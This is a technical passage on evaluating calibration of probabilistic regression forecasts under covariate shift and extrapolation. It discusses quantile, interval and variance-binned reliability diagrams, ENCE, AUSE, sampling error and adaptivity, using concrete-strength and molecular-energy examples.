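Let the forecast be Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Suppose first that the mean is right but the errors are twice as large as stated, so outcomes follow a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation 2s. The forecast's p quantile is m + s·z_p, where z_p is the standard normal quantile, and an outcome falls at or below it with probability

$$C(p) = \Phi(z_p / 2).$$

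Now suppose instead that the spread is right but the mean is one standard deviation too low, so outcomes centre on m + s. Then

$$C(p) = \Phi(z_p - 1).$$

| Stated | Observed, errors twice the stated spread | Observed, mean one spread too low |
|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 21% | 0.4% |
| 25% quantile | 37% | 5% |
| 50% quantile | 50% | 16% |
| 75% quantile | 63% | 37% |
| 95% quantile | 79% | 74% |
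| 50% interval | 26% | 33% |
| 90% interval | 59% | 74% |

The quantile curve crosses the diagonal at the median when the errors are too large, and lies entirely below the diagonal when the mean is too low. In a ten-bin PIT histogram with the large errors, 26% of cases fall in each end bin and about 5% in each of the two middle bins. With the low mean, 1% fall in the first bin and 39% in the last.

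The interval curve lies below the diagonal both when the mean is too low and when the stated spread is too small. A forecast with the right mean and errors 1.47 times the stated spread covers 74% of outcomes at the 90% level, the same as the forecast with the low mean. At the 50% level, the two cover 35% and 33% respectively. On real data, a reader could not tell the two curves apart by eye.

### Why extrapolation calls for both diagrams

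Within the training range, fitting the model keeps its mean close to the typical outcome, so errors there are often in the predicted spread. Outside that range, the training data do not constrain the mean. A model trained on early tests of concrete may predict too little or too much strength for old concrete, and the interval diagram does not show which.

Suppose the forecast for a group of old specimens has a mean of 40 MPa and a standard deviation of 5 MPa, while their strengths average 45 MPa with the same standard deviation. The 90% intervals cover 74% of specimens. An engineer who sees only that figure might conclude that the spread is too small and widen it by 39%. The 90% intervals then cover 90% of specimens, the 80% intervals 78% and the 50% intervals 45%, so the interval curve runs close to the diagonal. But only 16% of specimens are weaker than the forecast median, and nearly all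 the specimens outside the intervals are stronger than the upper limit.

The direction of the error matters more when the predicted mean is too high. If strengths average 35 MPa, the interval diagram is the same as for 45 MPa, but 84% of specimens are weaker than the stated median. With the original spread, 26% are weaker than the stated 5% quantile, which a designer might take as a safe lower bound.

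The quantile diagram can also mislead. If the predicted mean is one spread too low for half the old specimens and one spread too high for the other half, the pooled curve passes through 50% at the median, with 13% of outcomes at or below the 5% quantile and 87% at or below the 95% quantile. That looks like a forecast with the right mean and too little spread. Separate diagrams for different inputs can distinguish these cases if the analyst splits the specimens where the bias changes sign.

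### Summary errors and what they lose

Papers often reduce the diagram to one number. Kuleshov and colleagues use a weighted sum of squared gaps:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,(p_j - \hat p_j)^2.$$

In their experiments every weight is 1, so the sum grows with the number of levels. A curve that misses by 0.1 at every level scores 0.1 with ten levels and 1 with a hundred. They also suggest weights proportional to the number of outcomes at or below each quantile, which reduces the influence of levels with few data. An error at the 10% quantile then counts for less than an equal error at the 90% quantile.

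The mean absolute gap avoids the dependence on the number of levels:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |p_j - \hat p_j|.$$

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, use the mean absolute gap between the curve and the diagonal, and note that others have used the mean squared gap. With many levels, the mean absolute gap approaches the area between the curve and the diagonal, which is the measure of miscalibration in Zhao and colleagues' impossibility theorem. Squaring gives large gaps more influence. With ten levels and all other gaps zero, one gap of 0.3 gives the same mean squared gap as nine gaps of 0.1, but a mean absolute gap of 0.03 instead of 0.09.

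Seligmann and colleagues apply the mean absolute gap to central intervals and confusingly call it the quantile calibration error. They also define a signed version, the average of observed minus stated coverage. For intervals, a negative value indicates mostly overconfidence and a positive value mostly underconfidence. On a quantile diagram, however, a negative value means that the predictions are too low overall.

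For the two distortions, the values with many levels are:

| | Quantile, absolute | Quantile, signed | Interval, absolute | Interval, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors twice the stated spread | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Mean one spread too low | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Mean one spread too high | 0.26 | +0.26 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

The drifting mean is the milder of the two faults when measured by interval error, but the worse when measured by quantile error. A calibration error is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which diagram it summarises, how many levels it covers, and whether it squares the gaps.

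The signed gap also misses faults that cancel across levels. Suppose half the specimens have errors half as large as stated, and the other half have errors twice as large. The 50% intervals then cover 54% of outcomes and the 90% intervals cover 79%, but the signed gap averaged over all levels is exactly zero. Seligmann and colleagues warn of this but consider it rare in practice, because most of their models were either overconfident almost everywhere or underconfident almost everywhere. Their supporting diagrams all come from classification tasks. They report the signed and unsigned errors together, which guards against cancellation between levels.

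Opposite faults at different inputs can still cancel in the mean absolute gap. In the same example the gap is about 0.05 over all specimens but 0.20 within each half, because the faults of the two halves offset each other in the count at each level before the absolute value is taken. If covariate shift changes the proportions of the two halves, the pooled error can rise fourfold with no change in the model.

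### Sampling error

Each point on the diagram is a proportion from a finite sample. If the true share at a level is p and the n cases are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At the 90% level, the standard error of the observed coverage is about 0.04 with 50 cases and 0.01 with 1,000. For the 281 concrete specimens older than 28 days it is 0.018, so a calibrated model's 90% intervals could easily cover anywhere from 86% to 94% of them. The standard error is largest at the median, where it is 0.07 with 50 cases.

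For one level chosen in advance, the binomial distribution gives an exact test of coverage, as Gneiting and Resin note. If 10 of 50 outcomes fall outside their 90% intervals, coverage is 80%, and a calibrated model would have that many misses or more about 2.5% of the time. Banking regulators use the same idea to check banks' forecasts of large losses. Testing every level on the diagram will produce some low p-values by chance, so a test of the whole curve should use a single statistic. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal, which must exceed about 0.19 with 50 cases and 0.04 with 1,000 to be significant at the 5% level.

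Consistency bands put sampling error on the plot itself. They show where the curve would probably lie if the forecast were calibrated. Since a calibrated forecast has uniform PIT values, Gneiting and Resin can simulate them without the model:

1. Draw n random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each test case.
2. Compute the curve that these numbers would give.
3. Repeat many times, for example 1,000.
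4. At each level, mark the range that holds the middle 90% of the simulated curves.

With 50 cases, the 90% band at the median runs from about 0.38 to 0.62. The 90% coverage applies to each quantile level separately, so a calibrated forecast's curve falls outside the band at one or more levels more than 10% of the time.

*Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression*, a software manual by Dimitriadis and Jordan, offers both consistency bands and confidence bands for forecasts of yes-or-no events. The consistency band surrounds the diagonal and is built on the assumption that the forecast is calibrated. The confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and indicates how far the true curve might be from it. An engineer who already expects miscalibration on old concrete may care more about the size of the miscalibration, and so need the confidence band.

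Sampling error also tends to raise the summary errors, because positive and negative gaps no longer cancel once they are squared or converted to absolute values. With n test cases, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected mean absolute gap of about 0.31/√n on the quantile diagram, which is 0.044 for 50 cases and 0.010 for 1,000. A model can therefore appear to lose calibration under shift only because the shifted test set is smaller than the training-range one.

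Dheur and Ben Taieb used simulation to account for the calibration error that even a perfectly calibrated model shows on a finite test set. They trained neural networks on 57 tabular datasets with between 135 and 50,000 examples, kept 10% of each for testing, and averaged the calibration error over five random splits. They then simulated 10,000 such averages for a perfectly calibrated model. After correcting for running 57 tests, they rejected calibration on 11 datasets, but this does not establish calibration on the other 46. The smallest dataset had about 14 test cases, for which even a calibrated model has an expected gap of about 0.08.

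### Repeated measurements of one unit

The formulas above assume independent cases, but test data often contain groups of related ones. For example, a laboratory may test twenty specimens from one batch of concrete. If the model misjudges the batch, it misses many of the twenty together. Similarly, Kuleshov and colleagues computed calibration over all individual pixels in their experiment on estimating depth from photographs, so one image whose overall depth the model misjudged would contribute many misses at once.

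If there are k measurements per unit and misses within a unit have correlation r, the variance of the observed share grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. For 1,000 specimens from 50 batches of 20, with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5. The standard error at 90% is then 0.031, compared with 0.0095 from the formula for independent measurements. The 1,000 specimens give about the same precision as 95 independent ones.

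A band from independent uniform draws is much too narrow for grouped data, so a calibrated model will often appear to fail. An analyst can resample whole batches with replacement and redraw the curve each time to get a confidence band that accounts for the grouping. With only a few batches, no resampling scheme will give a reliable band. Having too few batches is more likely under extrapolation, because the data beyond the training range may come from a handful of mixes or sites, even if each one supplied many readings.

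Forecasts over time raise a similar problem, since neighbouring errors are related. Gneiting and colleagues note that even ideal two-step-ahead forecasts can have PIT values that depend on their immediate neighbours. Complicated dependence, especially in space, often hinders formal tests.

### Quantile diagrams that condition on the forecast

The quantile diagram pools all the forecasts at each quantile level. *Model Diagnostics and Forecast Evaluation for Quantiles*, a review by Gneiting, Wolffram, Jordan, Lerch and colleagues (2023), treats this kind of check as unconditional calibration. It contrasts this with quantile calibration in Gneiting and Resin's sense, which is stricter because it requires a quantile forecast to be right given its own value.

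The unfocused forecaster, whose forecasts are half a unit too high or too low at random, passes the pooled check but fails the conditional one. States near 0 are more common than extreme ones, so a forecast median of 2 more often comes from a state of 1.5 shifted up than from a state of 2.5 shifted down. When the forecast median is 2, the true median of the outcomes is therefore about 1.6, and 65% of outcomes fall below the forecast median. When the forecast median is −2, 35% fall below it. Pooled over all cases, the share is 50%.

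To draw a conditional diagram, an analyst must group cases with similar forecasts, and the picture can change with the grouping. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, removed that choice for forecasts of yes-or-no events. They called their approach CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible, and based on the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm. Gneiting and Resin extended it to quantiles and other summaries of a distribution. For one level p, the method works as follows:

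1. Sort the test cases by their predicted p quantile.
2. Give each case its own group, with its outcome as the group's estimate.
3. Wherever one group's estimate is higher than the next group's, merge the two, and use the p quantile of all their outcomes as the new estimate.
4. When the estimates no longer decrease anywhere, plot them against the predicted quantiles.

Six specimens are enough to follow the steps for the median, in MPa:

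| Predicted median | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured strength | 38 | 36 | 43 | 44 | 41 | 52 |
| Estimate after merging | 36 | 36 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 52 |

The outcomes 38 and 36 are out of order, so their groups merge, and the lower of the two middle values, 36, becomes the estimate. The outcomes 44 and 41 merge into a group with an estimate of 41. This estimate is below the preceding outcome, 43, so all three outcomes merge into a group with a median of 43.

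Three of the six strengths lie below their predicted medians and three lie above, so the PIT-based diagram is exactly on the diagonal at 50%. The CORP diagram lies above the diagonal for weak mixes and below it for strong ones, because the predicted differences between mixes are too large. If builders start ordering only strong mixes, most predictions will be too high. The CORP diagram shows this problem before the shift, using only the original forecasts and outcomes.

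A quantile reliability diagram shows the error in the units of the outcome. For example, a point at (60, 52) means that specimens with a predicted median of 60 MPa have an actual median of about 52 MPa. Each quantile level needs its own diagram, whereas the PIT-based plot shows all levels at once.

Gneiting and Resin also measure how much the score improves when the merged estimates replace the predictions. For the median, the score is the mean absolute error, which falls from 5.0 to 0.8 MPa in the example. They divide the improvement into an unconditional part, which is the gain from adding the best single constant to every prediction, and a conditional part, which is the rest. The predictions here are already balanced, so no constant helps and the whole 4.2 MPa is conditional. A uniform drift of the mean during extrapolation would appear in the unconditional part. With only six points,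 much of the improvement is overfitting.

The method assumes that the true quantile never falls as the predicted one rises. If this assumption fails, the diagram has flat stretches, which still indicate miscalibration but hide the decrease.

Consistency bands are harder to build here than for PIT values. Gneiting and Resin either simulate new outcomes from the model's predictive distributions or resample its errors. If the model's stated spread is too small, simulation makes the band too narrow, and a correct median may appear to fail. Resampling, which Gneiting and Resin call crude, avoids this problem but assumes the errors are unrelated to the predictions. That is doubtful in extrapolation, where errors tend to grow as predictions move away from the range seen in training.

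They recommend checking the pooled diagrams first, since a gross failure there generally rules out the stricter kinds of calibration too. Their example uses 59 quarterly Bank of England inflation forecasts. One quarter ahead, the PIT-based curve falls outside its 90% band in places, and the diagram for the 75% quantile shows only minor departures. At four quarters or more, the departures are much larger.

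A quantile forecast can be calibrated conditional on its own value without being calibrated conditional on the input. The climatological forecaster gives the same 90% quantile every time, so its CORP diagram is a single point. The point lies on the diagonal at (1.81, 1.81) on the original data and moves to (1.81, 3.81) when the state shifts to N(2,1).

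## Reliability diagrams that compare predicted and observed error size

A quantile diagram counts how often outcomes fall below the levels a model states. When a model gives a mean and a standard deviation, an analyst can also check directly whether its errors are as large as it predicts. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, define calibration this way. Among all cases with the same predicted variance, the mean squared error should equal that variance:

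$$\mathrm{E}\big[(Y-\mu(X))^2 \mid \sigma(X)^2 = s^2\big] = s^2 \quad \text{for every } s^2,$$

where μ(X) and σ(X)² are the mean and variance of the predictive distribution.

An exact variance usually occurs only once in a test set, so the diagram groups similar ones:

1. Sort the test cases by predicted variance.
2. Divide them into N bins with equal numbers of cases.
3. In each bin B_j, compute the root mean variance (RMV) and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

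$$\mathrm{RMV}_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|B_j|}\sum_{i \in B_j}\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE}_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|B_j|}\sum_{i \in B_j}(y_i-\mu_i)^2}.$$

4. Plot RMSE against RMV, beside the diagonal.

A point above the diagonal indicates overconfidence. If a bin of concrete specimens has an RMV of 5 MPa and an RMSE of 10 MPa, its errors are twice as large as the model predicts.

The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) averages the relative gaps:

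$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_j-\mathrm{RMSE}_j|}{\mathrm{RMV}_j}.$$

Dividing by RMV keeps the bins with large variances, where errors are naturally larger, from dominating the average.

Papers differ on whether they take the square roots of the mean variance and the mean squared error before comparing them. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, do not. If errors are twice the stated spread in every bin, ENCE is 1 with the roots and 3 without them, and if errors are half the stated spread, it is 0.5 with the roots and 0.75 without. A bin whose variance is too large contributes less than 1 in both versions, so an ENCE above 1 means at least one bin is overconfident.

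### The objection to average calibration

Levi and colleagues proposed the diagram because they found average calibration too easy to achieve. The curve on a quantile diagram never decreases, so isotonic recalibration can always move it onto the diagonal, up to sampling error, even if the predicted spreads are unrelated to the size of the errors.

They demonstrated this with synthetic data, drawing 50,000 inputs x evenly between 0.1 and 1 and giving each an outcome from a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation x. They trained a network to predict the outcome, but drew the predicted standard deviation for each case at random between 1 and 10. After they applied the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues, fitted on 6,000 separate cases, the stated and observed levels matched almost perfectly, but the recalibrated standard deviations were still unrelated to the true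 ones.

They also give an exact example that needs no recalibration. Let the outcome y be standard normal, and let the forecast be a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) centred on 0 with scale |z|, where z is an independent standard normal number. The ratio of two independent standard normal numbers follows the standard Cauchy distribution, so y/|z| does too. The PIT values are therefore exactly uniform, even though the scale of each forecast is random and independent of the outcome.

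The variance-binned diagram shows that the spreads in the synthetic data are random. Because the errors are unrelated to the spread, their typical size is the same in every bin and the points form a flat line. If the network predicts the mean correctly, the RMSE is about 0.61 in each bin. Levi and colleagues' own recalibration method multiplies every standard deviation by one constant, so it cannot correct the flat line. The best-fitting constant would shrink the range of spreads from 1–10 to about 0.19–1.9. Errors would then be about three times the stated spread in the lowest bins and a third of it in the highest, giving an ENCE of about 52%.

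An earlier version of the paper (2019) also includes an experiment in which the network was trained to predict its standard deviations, which it learned almost perfectly. After recalibration with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, the quantile diagrams for the learned and random standard deviations looked almost the same, but the variance-binned diagrams differed clearly.

Random spreads would also fail under covariate shift. If the new inputs were all close to 1, the typical error would rise from 0.61 to about 1, but the distribution of spreads would stay the same, so the model would become overconfident on average.

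The objection concerns the check more than the recalibration method, which works well when the original spreads are informative. Levi and colleagues took an object detector trained on a general photograph collection and recalibrated its uncertainty on about 6,000 images of road scenes. They then tested it on about 1,500 others, containing 37,000 objects. The detector predicts four numbers for the box around each object, and the ENCE for each was:

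| Predicted number | Before recalibration | One constant factor | Method of Kuleshov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

Before recalibration, the curves rose but lay entirely above the diagonal, so the detector's predicted errors increased with the observed errors but were too small. Scaling the predictions by constant factors between 1.1 and 1.2 removed much of the gap. Finding those factors required labelled road scenes, so an analyst who has no outcomes for the new inputs cannot find them this way.

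### Limits of the variance-binned diagram

Squaring the errors removes their direction. For the old specimens, the forecast mean was 40 MPa and the average strength was 45 MPa, with a standard deviation of 5 MPa for both the forecast and the strengths. The RMSE is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 MPa, and it would be the same if the strengths averaged 35 MPa. The point on the diagram would also be the same if the forecast mean were correct and the strengths had a standard deviation of 7.1 MPa.

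The point can lie on the diagonal even when the predictions are biased. If the stated median is 40 MPa and the strengths average 44 MPa with a standard deviation of 3 MPa, the RMSE is √(4² + 3²) = 5 MPa. This equals the stated standard deviation, yet 91% of the specimens are stronger than the stated median. Some analysts compare the stated variance with the variance of the errors, which ignores the average error. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, notes that this variance equals the mean squared error only when the errors are unbiased. A quantile diagram for the same bin would reveal the bias.

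The diagram also averages over different inputs that have the same stated variance. Suppose a model states a spread of 5 MPa for both young and old specimens, and the RMSE is 3 MPa for the young ones and 6.4 MPa for the old ones. With equal numbers of each, the RMSE of the bin is 5 MPa and the point lies on the diagonal. If builders then order only old concrete, the bin's RMSE rises to 6.4 MPa. Pernot uses "consistency" for calibration given the stated uncertainty and "adaptivity" for calibration given the inputs. Levi and colleagues' definition requires only consistency, so they go too far in presenting it as calibration for each individual example.

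The number of bins affects ENCE most when a model is nearly calibrated. Sampling error keeps ENCE above zero even for a perfect model, as it does for the mean absolute gap on a quantile diagram, and smaller bins make that error larger. For M test cases with Gaussian errors, the expected ENCE of a calibrated model is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{\pi M}}.$$

Pernot's simulation with 5,000 cases gives an ENCE of 5% for 36 bins, as this formula predicts. For the 281 concrete specimens older than 28 days, a perfect model would have an ENCE of about 11% with ten bins. When a model is badly miscalibrated, its gaps mostly have the same sign, so ENCE depends little on the number of bins.

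Pernot therefore advises comparing ENCE values only when the binning is identical. To test whether a model is calibrated, he computes ENCE for several numbers of bins N, fits a straight line to ENCE against √N, and checks whether the line could pass through zero at N = 0. On 13,885 predicted molecular energies, earlier researchers had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins and called it low. Pernot's line crossed the axis at about 2%, a small error that sampling alone did not explain. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression (2023)* recommends at least 30 cases per bin, which would allow at most nine bins for the old concrete.

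A few extreme errors can also inflate ENCE. In Pernot's molecular data, these errors all fell in the bin with the largest uncertainties, and their effect faded only as the number of bins grew. Pernot instead divides each error by its stated standard deviation and checks whether the variance of these ratios is 1 in each bin. Extreme cases affected this measure less.

Despite these problems, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, rated ENCE one of the two most dependable of the 13 measures they tested on 26 datasets. The measures often gave conflicting results on whether the same recalibration had helped, so a researcher could choose a measure that made a method look successful.

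### Variance calibration in the strict sense

The vertical axis must show the squared error around the prediction, not the variance of the outcomes. Gneiting and Resin show why with the ideal forecaster, whose forecast N(μ,1) is always the outcome's true distribution. Their strict definition of calibration requires the outcomes of all cases with the same stated variance to have that variance. The ideal forecaster always states a variance of 1, but the means also vary across cases with a variance of 1. The pooled outcomes therefore have a variance of 2, and the forecaster fails the definition even though every forecast is correct.

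The same forecaster passes Levi and colleagues' test because the squared distance between the outcome and μ averages 1. Every auto-calibrated forecaster with a finite variance also passes. The proof is therefore not an objection to the diagram, but it does rule out a similar-looking plot with the variance of the outcomes on the vertical axis.

Means and quantiles avoid this difficulty. If the outcomes average to the stated mean for each forecast, they also do so for any group of forecasts that state the same mean. But variance is measured around a centre, and pooling forecasts with different means changes that centre.

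### Ranking errors and stating their size

Uncertainty estimates can be useful even when their scale is wrong. An engineer who can test only some specimens, for example, needs only to know which predictions are most likely to be far off. A sparsification plot measures how well the estimates rank predictions in this way. The analyst removes the cases with the largest stated uncertainty, a few at a time, and plots the average error of those that remain. If the ranking is good, the curve falls steadily.

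*Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (Ilg, Çiçek et al., 2018) uses sparsification plots for networks that estimate how each pixel moves between video frames. Removing the 20% of pixels with the highest uncertainty halved one network's average error. To compare networks with different errors, the paper subtracts an oracle curve, which removes the pixels with the largest actual errors first, from each network's curve. The area under the resulting sparsification error curve is called AUSE.

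Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, gave the formal definition:

$$\mathrm{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{\mathrm{MAE}(S^U_\alpha) - \mathrm{MAE}(S^E_\alpha)}{\mathrm{MAE}(S)}\,d\alpha.$$

Here S is the test set and MAE is the mean absolute error. S^U_α is S without the fraction α of cases that have the largest stated uncertainty, and S^E_α is S without the fraction α that have the largest errors.

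Four specimens illustrate the difference between ranking and scale. Values are in MPa:

| | Specimen 1 | Specimen 2 | Specimen 3 | Specimen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Spread stated by model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Spread stated by model B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Model A ranks the errors by size perfectly, so its AUSE is 0, but every error is twice the predicted spread. Dividing all its spreads by ten would leave AUSE at 0 and make every error twenty times the predicted spread. Model B's overall scale is right, since its mean variance and mean squared error are both 30. But it ranks the errors in reverse order, and its AUSE, averaged over the four steps, is 0.6.

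Even the true distribution does not give an AUSE of 0, because the exact size of a random error can't be predicted. On synthetic data, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found that the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.59 when the noise was constant and 0.23 when it varied with the input, which made the errors easier to rank. AUSE therefore depends on the test set as well as the model, and it can improve as predictions get worse. When they added noise to the input images of a network that estimates depth from stereo photographs, the average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, but AUSE fell from 0.16 to 0.10.

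*Confidence curves for UQ validation* (Pernot, 2022) replaces the oracle with a curve computed as if each error were a random draw with the stated standard deviation. If the plot uses the RMSE, this reference is approximately the root mean variance of the remaining cases. The curve of a model that understates every error then lies above the reference, so the plot tests the scale of the uncertainties as well as their ranking. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) strongly advises against using the oracle when uncertainty is expressed as a variance.

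Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues also tested extrapolation. They trained a deep ensemble on inputs between 0 and 1, leaving out 0.35 to 0.65, then tested it on the whole range. Its AUSE was 0.60, close to the true distribution's 0.55, so it identified its large errors almost as well as possible. But its average negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model gives little probability to the observed values, was 36.4, compared with −1.6 for the true distribution. Another type of model with a similar-looking forecast had an AUSE of 1.39, which led them to question how stable AUSE is under small changes in a model.

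### Molecular energies inside and outside the training range

Tolloso and colleagues measured both ranking and scale under two shifts. Their models predict the energy of a molecular configuration, which is the types and positions of its atoms. The outcomes come from quantum-chemical calculations, and a given calculation always returns the same energy for the same configuration. The relation between input and outcome therefore stays fixed, so both shifts are covariate shifts.

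The training energies came from density functional theory, which takes relatively little computation, and from the coupled-cluster method, which is more accurate but takes far more. One scheme trained networks from scratch on 5,000 coupled-cluster energies. The other trained them first on 50,000 density functional theory energies and then fine-tuned them on 5,000 coupled-cluster energies. Each ensemble had ten neural networks that differed only in their random seeds, and each network predicted a mean and a variance.

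For the first shift, the researchers held out 40% of the 3,114 molecular systems for testing. For the second, they split each system's configurations by energy. They used the lower half for training, validation and in-range testing, used the configurations above the 55th percentile for out-of-range testing, and discarded those in between. They repeated the whole procedure on five random data splits, with 5,000 configurations in each test set. They excluded 13 to 16 high-energy configurations per split whose atoms were closer together than any in training, because a single one could dominate the results.

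The table gives ENCE, computed without square roots and with 15 bins, and Spearman's rank correlation between the ensemble's total variance and the squared error. A higher correlation means the variance is better at ranking predictions by error.

| Test set | ENCE, from scratch | ENCE, pretrained | Rank correlation, from scratch | Rank correlation, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known molecules | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
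| Unseen molecules | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Lower energies | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Higher energies | 1.64 | 2.97 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

On unseen molecules, calibration hardly changed and the ranking of errors improved slightly. At higher energies, the ranking improved much more, by both AUSE and rank correlation. The researchers explain that errors are larger at high energies and therefore easier to order. However, calibration error at higher energies rose about fourfold for the models trained from scratch and sevenfold for the pretrained ones. Pretraining improved accuracy and ranking on every test set but worsened calibration at higher energies.

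The reliability diagrams are in pairs, with the in-range test set on the left and the out-of-range set on the right, on the same logarithmic axes. Each point is one of 15 bins, averaged over the five splits, and a band shows how much the RMSE varied between splits. For the molecular shift, the two diagrams were nearly identical, with the total variance on the diagonal or slightly below it. For the energy shift, the in-range points stayed close to the diagonal and the out-of-range points lay far above it. If every bin is overconfident, an ENCE of 1.64 in this version corresponds to errors about 1.6 times the stated spread, and 2.97 to errors about twice the spread. The paired diagrams also show a change in the direction of miscalibration, which ENCE doesn't measure. The in-range calibration error came mostly from variances that were too large.

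Models trained only on the cheap energies, and tested against them, were also overconfident at higher energies, so the fault did not come only from the scarcity of expensive data. The researchers traced it to the variances that the individual networks predict. Let V be the average of those variances, D the variance of the ten means, e the error of the ensemble's mean and e_m the error of network m. For every configuration,

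$$(V + D) - e^2 = \Big(V - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} e_m^2\Big) + 2D.$$

D is never negative, so the total variance V + D can fall below the squared error only if the networks underestimate their own squared errors by more than 2D. A plausible cause is that the networks learn their variances from training errors, which shrink as training continues. The networks then predict similarly small variances for configurations where their errors are still large.

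Tolloso and colleagues also tried to correct the variances with in-range data, by fitting an isotonic regression from predicted variance to squared error on the validation set and applying it to the test sets. In range, the correction cut ENCE from 0.44 to 0.20 for the models trained from scratch and from 0.43 to 0.15 for the pretrained ones. At higher energies, it raised ENCE from 1.64 to 6.42 and from 2.97 to 8.11, respectively. The raised values correspond to errors about 2.7 and 3 times the predicted spread. The ranking of predictions by variance barely changed, because the correction preserves the order of the variances except where it creates ties.

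The correction could not assign a variance larger than the largest value fitted on the validation set, and the high-energy errors were larger than any in that set. It was also fitted to variances that were mostly too large, so it probably reduced many that needed to increase. After recalibration, the in-range points all lay on the diagonal, but the high-energy points remained far above it. An analyst who saw only the left-hand diagram would have wrongly concluded that the recalibration had worked.

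Ranking configurations by uncertainty was still useful at higher energies. The researchers added 500 high-energy configurations to the training data, chosen either at random or by highest uncertainty, and continued training. For the pretrained models, choosing by uncertainty reduced the RMSE on other high-energy configurations by 2.3 to 2.5 meV per atom more than random choice did. For the models trained from scratch, the extra reduction was 0.8 to 1.6 meV per atom. The pretrained models gained more, although their predicted variances were further from the actual errors.

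## Separate diagrams for inputs inside and outside the training range

Tolloso and colleagues drew one diagram for lower energies and another for higher ones, and only the second showed that the recalibration had failed. Many test sets mix inputs from inside and outside the training range, so a single diagram averages the two groups. An analyst who has outcomes from both groups can draw a diagram for each, but must first decide which inputs count as outside. Some ways of forming groups make even a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated.

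### How pooling hides opposite faults

Suppose a model issues a Gaussian forecast with a spread (standard deviation) of 1.5 for every input, and its errors are Gaussian and centred on zero. For the 80% of test points inside the training range, the errors have a spread of 1. For the 20% outside it, they have a spread of 3.2. The 90% interval extends 1.645 × 1.5 ≈ 2.47 on each side of the prediction, so with Z standard normal, the coverage in the two groups is

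$$P(|Z| \le 2.47) \approx 0.986 \quad \text{and} \quad P(|Z| \le 2.47/3.2) \approx 0.56.$$

The pooled coverage is 0.8 × 0.986 + 0.2 × 0.56, or 90.1%. The same calculation at other levels gives:

| Nominal level | Inside | Outside | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 25% | 60% |
| 80% | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| 90% | 98.6% | 56% | 90.1% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 64% | 93% |

An analyst who checks only the pooled coverage of the 90% intervals would conclude that the model is well calibrated. The full pooled curve lies above the diagonal at the 50% level and below it at the 95% level. But forecasts whose tails are too light at every input would produce a similar pattern, so the analyst might respond by changing the shape of all the forecasts. The separate curves show that the intervals are too wide inside the training range, where the curve lies above the diagonal at every level, and too narrow outside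 it, where the curve lies below the diagonal.

Recalibration can remove even this warning. If the analyst fits the method of Kuleshov and colleagues to a large labelled sample with the same 80:20 mix, the pooled curve moves onto the diagonal at every level. But the recalibrated 50% intervals cover 58% of outcomes inside the training range and 20% outside it, and the 90% intervals cover 99% and 56%.

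Binning by predicted variance does not help either. Every input has the same stated variance, so the bins are arbitrary and each holds roughly the same mix of the two groups. The root mean square error in each bin is about 1.69, so the points lie just above the diagonal at a stated spread of 1.5. Separating inputs inside and outside the training range instead gives one point with a root mean square error of 1 and another with 3.2.

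### Adaptivity

Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, uses the name "adaptivity" for the property that this model lacks. Let Z be the error divided by the stated standard deviation. Average calibration requires the mean of Z² to be close to 1 over the whole test set, and adaptivity requires this among cases with the same input features:

$$\langle Z^2 \mid X = x \rangle \simeq 1 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

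In the worked example, the mean of Z² is 1.27 over all points, 0.44 inside the training range and 4.55 outside it. Calibration given the input is called adaptivity, a term that comes from research on conformal prediction, as *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* explains. Consistency is calibration given the stated uncertainty. A model can pass a check of one and fail a check of the other, unless its stated uncertainty always rises or always falls with the input. Pernot calls adaptivity a blind spot in chemistry and materials science, because the usual diagrams there use only errors and stated uncertainties.

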